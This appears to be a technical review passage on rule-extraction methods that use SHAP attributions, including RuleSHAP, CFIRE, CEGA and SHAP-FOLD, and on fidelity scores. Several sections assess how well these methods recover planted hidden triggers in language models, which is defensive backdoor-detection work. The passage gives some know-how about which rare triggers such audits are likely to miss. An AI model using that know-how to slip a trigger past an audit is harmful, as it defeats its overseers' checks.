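How often do two features meet on a path? Suppose a planted trigger needs features A and B, whose probabilities of being drawn are $p_A$ and $p_B$. Each of the five levels has its own draw, and the same feature can come up again. The probability that both appear is

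$$1-(1-p_A)^5-(1-p_B)^5+(1-p_A-p_B)^5$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that A never appears and that B never appears. Both include the case where neither appears, so the last term adds that case back once. With equal weights on eleven features, this gives $1-0.621-0.621+0.367=0.125$. The table compares this with two cases in which the SHAP weights give half of the total to the trigger's features:

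| Weights of A and B | At least one on the path | Both on the path | Expected trees out of 300 with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 and 1/11 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 37 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 167 |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 62 |

Sovrano's proof sketch for this step covers only the "at least one" column. With $q$ for the total weight of the relevant features and $L$ levels, the probability that at least one appears is $1-(1-q)^L$, which is higher than under uniform sampling whenever the relevant features have more than their equal share of the weight. This result is correct, but the last two rows have the same $q$ and very different chances of producing the conjunction. Uneven weights are a realistic concern because a background at the minimum can lower the weight of a feature whose condition requires a low rating. If A has weight 0.45 and B falls below about 0.03, the pair becomes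 less likely than under uniform sampling.

Replacing $L$ with $LK$ extends the sketch to $K$ independent paths. According to XGBoost's documentation, the library draws features once for each new depth level in a tree. All nodes at the same depth therefore test the same feature, and the up to 32 paths through a tree share one sequence of five features. For this calculation, $K$ is the number of trees, 300, rather than the number of paths, which is in the thousands. Drawing a new feature at every node would make the paths more varied, but XGBoost doesn't support that with exact split search, which Sovrano uses.

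Even with uniform sampling, 300 trees will almost certainly include any relevant feature, and both features of a relevant pair. Weighting must therefore help by making the right combination appear more often and with fewer other conditions. The exception is a trigger whose features have extremely low weights. At 0.005 each, the expected number of trees containing both features is 0.15, so most runs would have no candidate for the LASSO to choose.

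These figures assume that every path reaches its fifth level. A branch can stop earlier if a split wouldn't reduce the error or would leave fewer than four topics on one side. Sovrano also states that the sketch doesn't establish that the trigger will be recovered, since recovery also requires useful thresholds, a non-zero coefficient after the LASSO and a high rank.

### From paths to candidate rules

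Even when a path tests both features, RuleFit may not produce a rule with only those two, because every rule starts at the root. If a path tests A, then C, then B, the rules are {A}, {A, C} and {A, C, B}, but not {A, B}.

A path converted in this way gives {A, B} only if A and B both appear before any other feature. The probability is 0.018 with equal weights, 0.17 with weights of 0.25 each, and 0.063 with weights of 0.45 and 0.05, which is about 5, 50 and 19 trees out of 300. Weighting therefore increases the number of clean rules proportionally more than the number of rules that contain the pair among other conditions. Weights of 0.25 each multiply the number of clean rules by about nine and the number of trees containing the pair by four and a half.

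Spadaccini and colleagues, whose method is also named RuleSHAP, instead recombine the conditions on a path in every possible way, so any path that contains both A and B produces the rule {A, B}, whatever their order. A path with five separate conditions gives 31 rules instead of 5, which makes the later selection harder. To compensate, they shrink the coefficients of rules with many conditions more strongly towards zero. Someone implementing Sovrano's method could borrow the recombination, but would also need a similar way to discourage long rules.

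A feature can also appear twice on the same path, which turns a threshold into a range. A trigger that applies to a middle rating needs such a range. For example, isolating a rating of 3 out of 5, or 0.6 after scaling, takes two splits on the same feature, "above 0.5" and "at most 0.7". The probability that a feature comes up at least twice in five levels is 0.07 with a weight of 1/11 and 0.37 with a weight of 0.25.

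### Dividing the penalty by the weight

The LASSO receives a matrix $X$ with a row for each topic and a column for each candidate rule. An entry is 1 where the rule fires and 0 elsewhere. With $v$ for the recorded values of the output measure, RuleSHAP solves

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert v-Xw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\omega_j|w_j|,\qquad \omega_j=\frac{1}{\rho_{r_j}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\rho_{r_j}$ is the average weight of the features in rule $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high average weight lowers the penalty on a rule. Unlike RuleFit's formula, this one has no linear terms.

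Suppose features A, B and C have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and ignore $\epsilon$. To see what the penalties do, let each rule in turn be the true one. It fires on a quarter of the topics, it raises the output by 1, and no other rule is in the fit. With an intercept, the solution is

$$\hat w=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda\,\omega}{s(1-s)}\Big)$$

where $s$ is the rule's coverage. At $\lambda=0.02$ the results are:

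| True rule | Average weight | Relative penalty $\omega$ | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.5 | 2 | 0.79 |
| {A, B} | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| {A, C} | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.64 |
| {C} | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

All four rules have the same coverage and effect, and the method drops one only because its feature has a low SHAP weight. The trees test a true condition on such a feature less often, and the LASSO penalises it more heavily when they do. Both steps use the same weights, so the second can't correct a mistake in the first.

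Averaging the weights can also favor two rules with an unnecessary condition over one simpler rule. A rule on C alone has a relative penalty of 10, but adding a condition on A reduces it to 3.3. Suppose A's SHAP weight is too high, and the output really rises by 1 wherever C holds, regardless of A. A tree that tests A and then C can produce two rules, one for C with A above its threshold and one for C with A at or below it. Together they cover the same topics as {C}. Giving each a coefficient of 1 produces a total penalty of about 6.7, compared with 10 for {C}.

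If A is above its threshold on half the topics, independently of C, the solution at $\lambda=0.02$ gives both rules a coefficient of 0.29 and leaves {C} out. The list then contains two rules that mention A, although A is unrelated to the output. An ordinary LASSO would give the pair a penalty of 2 and {C} a penalty of 1, so it would choose {C}. The pair has the smaller penalty whenever A's weight is more than three times C's. A reader can catch this by looking for rules that differ only in which side of one threshold they use, and adding them together.

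RuleSHAP chooses the overall strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the rules on part of the topics and measures the error on the rest. The R package pre produces shorter lists partly because it chooses more cautiously, using the "one standard error" rule to take the simplest model whose error is close to the best. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019) describes this choice. This method would be easy to try in RuleSHAP too, though a larger $\lambda$ removes rules on weak features first.

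### When the weighted LASSO selects the right rules

Sovrano's theoretical argument for the weighted penalty is based on the adaptive LASSO, which Zou introduced in 2006. That method makes an initial estimate $\tilde\beta_j$ of each coefficient, then runs a LASSO with penalty $\lambda|\tilde\beta_j|^{-\gamma}|\beta_j|$, so predictors with initial estimates further from zero get lighter penalties. *Some Two-Step Procedures for Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2008) recounts Zou's proof that the adaptive LASSO has the "oracle properties" for a fixed number of predictors. This means that, with enough data, it selects the right predictors and estimates their coefficients as well as if the right predictors had been known beforehand.

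RuleSHAP's penalty has the same form, with SHAP weights in place of the initial estimates. Let $S$ be the set of candidate rules that truly belong in the model. Sovrano gives two conditions on how the penalties behave as the number of topics $N$ grows:

$$\lambda_N\max_{j\in S}\omega_j\to 0,\qquad \sqrt N\,\lambda_N\min_{j\notin S}\omega_j\to\infty$$

Under the first condition, the penalty on every true rule fades away, so its coefficient can approach the correct value. The second condition keeps irrelevant rules out by requiring their penalty to shrink more slowly than their chance associations with the output, which shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For the argument to hold, the penalties on irrelevant rules must also become stronger than those on true ones, the candidate rules must be distinguishable in the data, and the true effects must be large enough to detect.

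Good initial estimates are therefore critical. *Adaptive sparse group LASSO in quantile regression* (2019) notes that Zou's result requires initial estimates whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. *High-dimensional Penalized Linear IV Estimation & Inference using BRIDGE and Adaptive LASSO* (2025), which covers the case of more predictors than observations, calls a good initial estimator the "strong prerequisite" for the method's success. It requires a property called zero-consistency, part of which is that even the largest initial estimate among the irrelevant predictors tends to zero.

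SHAP weights don't automatically have this property. The permutation explainer's estimates contain random error, and taking absolute values turns that error into a positive weight. Adding topics doesn't remove this weight if the number of feature orders per topic stays the same. An irrelevant feature can also gain weight through the nearest-neighbour lookup if it is correlated with a relevant one.

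A deeper difficulty remains even if every feature has exactly the right weight. The weights belong to features, but the LASSO chooses among rules. Compare two candidates for a trigger that lengthens explanations:

- commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5
- commonality at most 0.7 and positivity above 0.5

Both rules mention the same two features, so they have the same penalty, however many topics there are. If the first is the true rule, the second is irrelevant, yet its penalty never exceeds the true rule's. The adaptive-LASSO penalty can help RuleSHAP discard rules about the wrong features, but not choose the right threshold. That choice depends on the fit to the data, and the two rules disagree only on positive topics with a commonality rating of 3 out of 5. If there are few such topics, the LASSO may well keep the wrong rule or split the coefficient between the two.

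One remedy is to compute initial estimates for the rules themselves. *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009) analyses a two-stage version in which an ordinary LASSO supplies the initial estimates. Applied to the candidates here, it would give the two rules different penalties if their initial estimates differed in size. However, a rule with an initial estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so a constant like $\epsilon$ would be needed to let the rule re-enter the model.

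The number of candidates is a further obstacle. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves and gives 62 rules if every node below the root supplies one. Three hundred such trees could produce up to 18,600 candidates before duplicates are removed, which is more than the number of topics in any of Sovrano's collections. Zou's result assumes a fixed number of predictors, so it doesn't cover this case. *Adaptive sparse group LASSO in quantile regression* cites work by Huang and colleagues (2008) that extends the result to high dimensions under "partial orthogonality", which limits the correlation between relevant and irrelevant predictors. Rules cut from the same trees are often almost identical, so they fit that condition poorly.

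XGBoost also builds the candidate rules to fit the same outputs that the LASSO then uses to select among them. Spadaccini and colleagues describe this problem for random forests, where each tree is trained on about 63% of the observations, and warn that it leads to overfitting and overconfident results. In RuleSHAP, each tree is trained on 80% of the topics. To address the problem, Spadaccini and colleagues grow the rules on synthetic outcomes drawn around a first model's predictions, so that a rule can't be selected for matching the random error in the actual outcomes. A simpler precaution is to grow the trees on half of the topics and fit the LASSO on the other half, though this leaves fewer topics for each.

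### Ranking the rules that remain

RuleSHAP puts the rules with the largest absolute coefficients first. It leaves out the factor $\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$, by which RuleFit's ranking takes coverage into account.

Friedman and Popescu derive the factor from the usual way of comparing predictors in a linear model, which is to multiply each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation. The factor is $\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}=0.14$ for a rule that fires on 2% of topics and 0.5 for one that fires on half of them. RuleFit therefore ranks a common rule that adds 100 characters to an explanation (score 50) above a rare rule that adds 300 (score 42), while RuleSHAP ranks the rare rule higher.

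RuleSHAP's order makes sense in a search for hidden triggers, since a large change on a few inputs may be what the search is meant to find. But small groups can produce large differences by chance. In a collection of 4,180 topics, a rule with 2% coverage fires on about 84. If explanation lengths have a standard deviation of 500 characters, the average over 84 topics has a standard error of about 55 characters. Among 1,000 meaningless rules of that size, we would expect two or three to show an effect of more than 165 characters, which is larger than the genuine effect of the common rule. RuleFit's factor ranks these chance results lower, but it also lowers the rank of real triggers that are rare.

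The ranking can only reorder the rules that the LASSO keeps, and the LASSO shrinks the weights of rare rules more. The formula for $\hat w$ above divides the shrinkage by $s(1-s)$, which is 0.1875 at 25% coverage and 0.0196 at 2%. At $\lambda=0.02$, the LASSO keeps a rule {A, B} that fires on a quarter of the topics if its effect is above 0.27. If the same rule had 2% coverage, its effect would have to be above 2.55.

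Friedman and Popescu accept this handicap deliberately. They could remove part of it by dividing each rule by its standard deviation, which would lower the two minimum effects in the example to 0.12 and 0.36. They leave the rules unscaled because a rule with very small coverage depends on few observations, and penalising it makes the whole model less variable. RuleSHAP also leaves its rules as zeros and ones, so it keeps the handicap. It ignores coverage when it ranks rules, but coverage strongly affects which rules are selected for ranking. A rule for a rare trigger with a moderate effect can therefore be dropped before the ranking begins, and readers can't tell from the shorter list that it is missing.

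RuleSHAP's coefficients also depend partly on the SHAP weights. In the earlier table, four rules with identical effects got coefficients of 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0, with larger coefficients going to rules whose features had larger weights. If SHAP underrates one of a rule's features, the rule can therefore rank below another that changes the output just as much. Refitting the surviving rules without a penalty removes this distortion if the list is short enough and the rules don't overlap too much.

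For rare rules, Friedman and Popescu also suggest measuring importance within a chosen group of inputs. At a single input $x$, the importance of a rule with coefficient $\hat a_k$ is $|\hat a_k|\,|r_k(x)-s_k|$, and averaging this over the group gives a ranking for that group. Suppose the group is the 5% of topics with the longest explanations, and it includes every topic on which the rare rule fires. The rare rule then fires on 40% of the group. Its importance is 294 where it fires and 6 elsewhere, for an average of 121, while the common rule scores 50 on every topic. The rare rule now ranks first because it accounts for many of the longest explanations, which the reader can check.

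## Mining rules from the features SHAP marks as important

RuleSHAP averages the SHAP values over all inputs before it grows a tree, and this averaging made "and", "or" and "exclusive or" look the same. Rule mining keeps the attributions of each input separate. It lists the features with large SHAP values at each input, looks for groups of features that appear together in many of these lists, and turns each group into a rule. For the three small models, with (0,0) as the background, the lists are:

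| Model | Inputs with output 1 | Features with non-zero SHAP values there |
|---|---|---|
| and | (1,1) | {$x_1$, $x_2$} |
| or | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | {$x_1$}, {$x_2$}, {$x_1$, $x_2$} |
| exclusive or | (1,0), (0,1) | {$x_1$}, {$x_2$} |

The lists now differ, and the one for "and" shows that the features matter together, but the lists for "exclusive or" are incomplete. At (1,0) the output also depends on $x_2$ being 0, but $x_2$ is already 0 in the background, so its SHAP value is 0. A rule built from {$x_1$} alone would be wrong at (1,1). With all four inputs as the background, both features have a SHAP value of 0.25 at (1,0), so the list includes $x_2$ as well. Keeping the attributions separate doesn't remove the need to choose the background carefully.

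### From shopping baskets to rules

The search comes from shopping basket analysis, where a transaction is one customer's purchases and an itemset is a group of products. Here, a transaction is one input's list of important features or feature values. An itemset is frequent if enough transactions contain it.

SHAP-FOLD, from 2019, looks for high-utility itemsets instead. Each item has a utility in each transaction, such as its profit in a shop. SHAP-FOLD uses the SHAP value as the utility. A set's utility is the sum of its items' utilities over all transactions that contain the whole set. Shakerin and Gupta give an example with five transactions. Item c occurs in all five but has a total utility of only 13. The set {b, c, d, e} has the highest total of any set, 40, because it occurs in two transactions and its items add up to 20 in each.

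This measure is biased towards long sets. In the same example, {b, d} scores 30. Adding c raises the score to 34 because c occurs in the same two transactions, although it contributes only 1 and 3. A feature with little influence can therefore enter a rule unless an earlier step has removed it from the transactions.

SHAP-FOLD uses the highest-scoring set as the if-part of a rule. If the rule fires on too many inputs of the other class, the algorithm swaps the two classes and runs again to find exceptions. From an XGBoost model of car ratings, it produced a rule that a car is acceptable if its safety is high, unless it seats only two people or has a high maintenance cost. Exceptions can keep a list very short. On a chess endgame data set, SHAP-FOLD needed 3 rules where ALEPH, an older program that learns rules directly from data, needed 283, and both had an F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines precision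 $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true "yes" cases found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Numeric features must be divided into intervals before SHAP-FOLD starts because its itemset search needs discrete items. Shakerin and Gupta attribute this restriction to SHAP, but SHAP values exist for numeric features as well.

SHAP-FOIL, which Shakerin and Gupta (2020), in *White-box Induction From SVM Models*, designed for support vector machines, finds its intervals in the data. A support vector machine classifies an input $x$ by comparing it with a few training examples, the support vectors:

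$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big[\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)+b\Big]$$

$K$ measures how similar $x$ is to the support vector $x_i$. The support vector's class $y_i$ is 1 or −1, its weight is $\alpha_i$, and $b$ is a constant. SHAP-FOIL assigns every data point to the support vector with the largest term $\alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)$ and starts with the support vector that has the most points. It adds conditions to the rule in the order of that support vector's SHAP values. For a numeric feature, the condition runs from the smallest to the largest value among the assigned points. If the rule isn't accurate enough, the algorithm discards the rule and the support vector, then reassigns the points to other support vectors with smaller regions.

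One of its rules for heart disease requires a maximum heart rate between 106 and 154. The rule doesn't apply to a patient whose rate is 105, even though 106 is only the lowest value in one group of patients.

The F1 scores of these rules measure agreement with the true diagnosis, not with the support vector machine, though Shakerin and Gupta take them as evidence of high fidelity. On the heart data, the rules were 90% accurate and the machine 80%. If both figures are for the same patients, the rules and the machine disagree on at least 10% of them. The autism data set is a better test because the machine made practically no errors there, so the rules' 94% accuracy is also roughly their rate of agreement with the machine.

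### CEGA and GELPE

*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2023) presents CEGA, which works with any local explainer and mines association rules, which connect items that often occur together. With SHAP, CEGA cuts each numeric feature into five bins of equal width and drops features whose scores fall below 0.01. It makes two itemsets per input, one for each class, and puts each feature value into the itemset of the class it supports. This gives a rare class as many itemsets as a common one. However, the fixed bins limit precision. If ages run from 20 to 70, each bin is ten years wide, so no rule can have a threshold at 25.

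CEGA's standard output, a characteristic rule, runs the opposite way from an ordinary if-then rule: from a class to conditions that are typical of it. The strength of an association rule is its confidence, and the two directions have different ones:

$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{conditions})\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{conditions}\mid\text{class})$$

Suppose a lender's model accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, including 90 of the 100 who want a loan for a used car. The rule "if used car, then accept" has a confidence of 0.9, while "if accepted, then used car" has a confidence of 0.13. The second figure is the correct share of accepted applicants who want a used-car loan, but it is almost useless for judging how the model treats those loans.

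CEGA also computes confidence over explanations rather than people, which makes its numbers easy to misread. For German credit data, it gives "good credit, purpose = used car" a confidence of 0.993. A sensible reading is that borrowing for a used car nearly always counts in an applicant's favour, not that 99.3% of people with good credit borrow for one. The figure is calculated from itemsets, and when the absence of a category supports one class, CEGA adds that category to the itemset for the opposite class. It can therefore add "used car" to the itemset for good credit even when the applicant wants a loan for furniture.

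Alkhatib and colleagues tested CEGA on 20 two-class data sets with XGBoost models. They compared it with Anchors, which explains one prediction at a time by finding a rule whose conditions are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the values of the other features. On census data about income, Anchors reached an F1 of 0.85 with 378 rules, and CEGA reached 0.82 with 7. To turn a list of rules into predictions, the researchers used naive Bayes, which combines evidence from all the rules as if each were independent. The F1 of 0.82 therefore measures the rules and this classifier together, and someone using only the seven rules would probably predict less well.

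GELPE extracts rules from text classifiers, using attributions to choose the words and a decision tree to produce the rules. In *From large language models to small logic programs*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) applied it to BERT, a language model that they trained to classify short texts. GELPE averages each word's attributions over many texts and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring words for each class. It then records which of these words occur in each text and which pairs occur close together, and fits a decision tree to BERT's outputs. GELPE doesn't mine itemsets, and its averaging discards the same information as RuleSHAP's. A word outside the top $K$ can never appear in a rule.

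The cut-off can greatly affect how well the rules match the model. In detecting spam among YouTube comments, the tree built on SHAP's top 50 words per class agreed with BERT on 43.2% of comments, which is worse than chance. With 150 words, agreement rose to 80.8%. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to small variations of the input, gave 88% with 50 words. The SHAP version did better on tweets about the Baltimore protests, with 95.7% agreement at 50 words. On election tweets, SHAP produced only 16 rules, which agreed with BERT about 70% of the time, compared with nearly 77% for LIME's 130 rules. GELPE's rules also apply in order, so the sixteenth rule has the unwritten condition that the first fifteen have all failed.

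### How CFIRE builds its rules

CFIRE stands for "Closed Frequent Itemset Rules from Explanations". Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, designed it for classifiers on tables of data, and it accepts attributions from any local explainer. It handles each class separately:

1. Take the inputs that the black-box model assigns to the class, and list the features whose attributions at each input are above a threshold.
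2. Find the closed frequent sets among these lists.
3. For each set, fit the smallest box around the inputs whose lists contain it.
4. If the box also contains inputs of other classes, use a decision tree to split it into purer boxes.
5. Choose boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

A frequent set is closed if adding any other feature reduces the number of inputs that support it. For instance, if every input that lists age also lists income, then {age} isn't closed, and {age, income} replaces it.

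The steps are easiest to follow on a small case. A lender's model rejects applicants 1 to 6 and accepts 7 to 9. Income and debt are in thousands. The last column lists the features whose SHAP values are above the threshold:

| Applicant | Age | Income | Debt | Decision | Important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 18 | 2 | reject | age, income |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 3 | reject | age, income |
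| 3 | 21 | 25 | 9 | reject | age, income, debt |
| 4 | 45 | 22 | 12 | reject | income, debt |
| 5 | 52 | 60 | 30 | reject | debt |
| 6 | 38 | 24 | 14 | reject | income, debt |
| 7 | 23 | 40 | 2 | accept | |
| 8 | 50 | 23 | 1 | accept | |
| 9 | 40 | 70 | 20 | accept | |

Let a set be frequent if at least two of the six rejected applicants support it. Five sets qualify, and four of them are closed:

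| Set | Supporting applicants | Closed? | Smallest box | Accepted applicants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {age} | 1, 2, 3 | no | age 21–24 | 7 |
| {income} | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | yes | income 18–25 | 8 |
| {debt} | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | debt 9–30 | 9 |
| {age, income} | 1, 2, 3 | yes | age 21–24, income 18–25 | none |
| {income, debt} | 3, 4, 6 | yes | income 22–25, debt 9–14 | none |

The first row shows why CFIRE uses closed sets. {age} and {age, income} have the same three supporters, but the box for {age} also contains applicant 7, a 23-year-old with a good income whom the model accepts. Adding the income condition excludes this applicant and keeps all three supporters. *CFIRE* attributes CEGA's poor results in its tests to boxes that are too general, like the one for {age}.

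Closed sets also save a lot of work. If ten features always appear together, they have 1,023 non-empty subsets, all equally frequent, but only one is closed. The full list of frequent sets and their supports can be recovered from the closed ones. An algorithm can list the closed sets with a guaranteed limit on the time between one and the next, although there can still be many of them.

Two boxes in the table contain accepted applicants, so CFIRE splits them with a tree, which in this example tests only the features in the set. For {debt}, cuts halfway between neighbouring values separate applicant 9 and leave two boxes, debt 9–17 and debt 25–30. For {income}, removing applicant 8 leaves income 18–22.5 and income 23.5–25.

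The last step has to cover all six rejected applicants. Several boxes cover three of them, so let ties go to the box with more features. Whichever of the two-feature boxes comes first, the result is:

- age 21–24 and income 18–25
- income 22–25 and debt 9–14
- debt 25–30

An applicant who meets any of these rules gets "reject". A list of alternatives like this, where each is a conjunction (conditions joined by "and"), is in disjunctive normal form, and each alternative is called a term. The list is correct for all nine applicants, and each rule shows which features mattered together for the applicants it covers.

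Breaking ties the other way could give a second list of rules (income 18–22.5, debt 9–17 and debt 25–30) that is also correct for all nine applicants. Only the second list would reject a 50-year-old with an income of 20 and a debt of 1. The nine applicants aren't enough to tell which list is closer to the model, but running the model on such an applicant would settle it.

### How well CFIRE imitates its models

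*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports CFIRE's results on 14 data sets, with 50 neural networks trained on each. F1 here measures fidelity, meaning how well the rules agree with the network's labels. With KernelSHAP attributions, CFIRE reached an F1 of 0.92 on blood-donation data with about 4 terms, and 0.87 on credit data with about 23. LIME's attributions gave the same F1 on the credit data with only about 8 terms, so changing the explainer can sometimes make the rule list much shorter without reducing fidelity.

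CEGA's poor results in *CFIRE*'s tests may not carry over to other set-ups. On blood-transfusion data, Alkhatib and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for CEGA with SHAP, 0.86 for CEGA with Anchors, and 0.91 for Anchors alone. They explained XGBoost models, not neural networks, and naive Bayes may have compensated for rules that are too general to work by themselves.

CFIRE has failures of its own, mostly on data with more than two classes. Müller and colleagues give these averages for KernelSHAP attributions:

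| Data | Inputs used to extract rules | Network accuracy | F1 of the rules | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autouniv | 140 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 22.7 |
| Vehicle | 170 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 22.1 |
| Wine | 36 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| Beans | 1,050 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 37.1 |

The autouniv networks learned little, so there may be no simple pattern for rules to capture. That can't explain the result on wine, where the networks are almost perfect. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation either, because CFIRE does well on the beans data, which also has several classes.

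The number of inputs probably matters, because the smallest box around a few inputs is too small for the group they come from. If $n$ inputs support a box with $k$ independent numeric features, the share of the group that we should expect inside it is

$$\Big(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\Big)^k$$

The Wine dataset has three classes, so 36 inputs give about 12 for each. Even if all 12 supported one box with three features, the box would contain only about 61% of similar new inputs. With 100 supporting inputs, it would contain 94%. An analyst who can run the model on new data can easily get more inputs.

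Building rules for each class separately can also produce rules that contradict each other. A rule for rejection may test age and income while a rule for acceptance tests only debt, and one applicant can meet both. CFIRE then uses the rule with the highest accuracy on the extraction inputs, but the reader still sees two rules with opposite conclusions. With KernelSHAP, rules for different classes fired together on 13.0% of inputs in the blood-donation data and 79.3% in the credit data, so the credit lists could be confusing despite their F1 of 0.87.

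Müller and colleagues reduce the problem by pruning the rules that least often supply the final answer, for as long as accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance. Removing only the rules that never supplied the final answer shortened the KernelSHAP lists by 16% on average and reduced the overlap between classes by 21%. With a tolerance of 5%, list length and overlap both fell by nearly half, and the average F1 on new inputs hardly changed. On Autouniv, the rules were still ambiguous for 30–50% of inputs.

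Pruning suits a reader who wants to know how the model usually behaves. Someone looking for a hidden trigger would do better to read the full list first, because a rule for a rare condition decides few answers and is among the first that pruning removes. Even the full list may lack that rule, since a feature set needs a minimum number of supporting examples to become a candidate.

### Choosing between CFIRE and RuleSHAP

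| | CFIRE | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Use of SHAP values | A list of important features for each input | One weight per feature |
| Conditions | Boxes, usually with a lower and an upper limit | Thresholds, often open on one side |
| Then-part | A class | A change in a numerical output |
| When several rules fire | The most accurate one decides | Their coefficients add up |

The choice between CFIRE and RuleSHAP often depends on the kind of output. To use CFIRE on the length of a language model's explanations, an analyst would have to divide them into classes such as "long" and "short". An explanation just above the cut-off would then count the same as one ten times as long, and the rules couldn't show how many characters a condition adds. RuleSHAP estimates that number, though the LASSO shrinks it. For a classifier, CFIRE's rules are easier to use because a rule with no competing rule gives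 the class directly, whereas a reader of RuleSHAP's rules must add up every coefficient that applies.

Bounded conditions stay close to the data. The rule "age 21–24 and income 18–25" does not cover a 19-year-old, because no rejected applicant in the sample was that young. A tree might produce "age at most 31 and income at most 32.5". That rule covers the 19-year-old, probably correctly, but it also covers ages at which nobody has tested the model. On a scale with few values, the difference can disappear. Sovrano's topic ratings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the range 0.2 to 0.4 and the threshold "at most 0.5" select the same topics.

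CFIRE also depends more than RuleSHAP on the accuracy of each attribution. With too few feature orders, the permutation explainer can give a value of 0 to a feature that the model relies on, and CFIRE would leave that feature off the input's list. RuleSHAP averages over many inputs with different random orders, which restores much of the feature's weight. An analyst who chooses CFIRE should use more feature orders for each input and check that the lists of important features stay the same when the explainer runs again with another seed.

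The two methods' published scores aren't comparable, because the CFIRE tests used small neural networks on tabular data and Sovrano's used language models. If the output is a class and there is enough computing power, running both methods on the same model is a useful check. RuleSHAP can explain the probability of the class, and the two rule lists should then contain the same combinations of features. If a conjunction appears only in CFIRE's list, RuleSHAP's averaging may have hidden it. If it appears only in RuleSHAP's, one of its conditions may match the background, as $x_2=0$ did for "exclusive or", and so be missing from the lists of important features that CFIRE searches.

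## Measuring fidelity

Two rule lists can agree with each other and both misdescribe the black-box model, so checking an extraction also requires comparing the rules directly with the model. Every fidelity score does this on a stated set of inputs, but different scores measure different things, and the same rule can get 0.96 on one and 0.56 on another.

### Five scores for the same rule

Suppose a model rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants. A rule for predicting these rejections applies to 120 applicants, and the model rejects 90 of them.

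| | Model shows the behaviour | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 90 (true positives, TP) | 30 (false positives, FP) |
| Rule doesn't fire | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 870 (true negatives, TN) |

Label agreement is the share of all inputs on which the rule and the model match, here 960 of 1,000, or 0.96. Precision is the share of the rule's firings that are correct, 90 of 120, or 0.75. It means little without the rule's coverage, which is 0.12. Recall is 90 of 100, which gives an F1 of 0.82. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

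$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}=\frac{78{,}000}{97{,}488}=0.80$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. The differences between the scores are easier to see beside some bad rules:

| Rule | Agreement | Precision | Coverage | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule above | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Never fires | 0.90 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
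| Always fires | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Fires on 100 inputs at random | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fires on 20 inputs, all correctly | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

(The MCC formula gives 0/0 for a rule that always or never fires, and the usual convention is to count this as 0.)

A rule that never fires agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, so an agreement of 0.96 is much less impressive than it sounds. Precision alone would rank the last rule highest, although that rule misses four fifths of the behaviour. F1 avoids both problems but depends on which label counts as "yes". If the analyst scores the first rule on predicting *no* rejection, its F1 rises from 0.82 to 0.98, while its MCC stays at 0.80. MCC is therefore the safest single number for a rare behaviour, and Sovrano uses it to score RuleSHAP on planted triggers.

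Papers use "fidelity" for several of these scores. Ramon and colleagues use it for label agreement, and add an F1 version for unbalanced classes. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the precision of a single rule. The rule above has a fidelity of 0.96, 0.82 or 0.75, depending on which paper's definition is used.

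For numerical outputs, the usual score is $R^2$ against the model's output. With $f$ for the model, $g$ for the surrogate and $\bar f$ for the model's mean output,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

A surrogate that always outputs the model's average has an $R^2$ of 0. If the rule above outputs 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere, its $R^2$ is 0.56. If it instead outputs the model's average where it fires (0.75) and elsewhere (0.011), its $R^2$ rises to 0.64, which is the square of the MCC.

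*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses $R^2$ to measure how closely a linear surrogate follows a neural network. In several cases, surrogates with a high $R^2$ predicted the true values less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data. These surrogates matched most of the variation in the network's predictions but missed the part that made the network better than a simple model.

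Similarly, a surrogate can miss a rare trigger with little loss of $R^2$. Suppose the lengths of a language model's explanations have a standard deviation of 500 characters, and a hidden condition adds 300 characters on 1% of topics. The condition accounts for about 0.4% of the variance, so missing it entirely lowers the surrogate's $R^2$ by only about 0.004.

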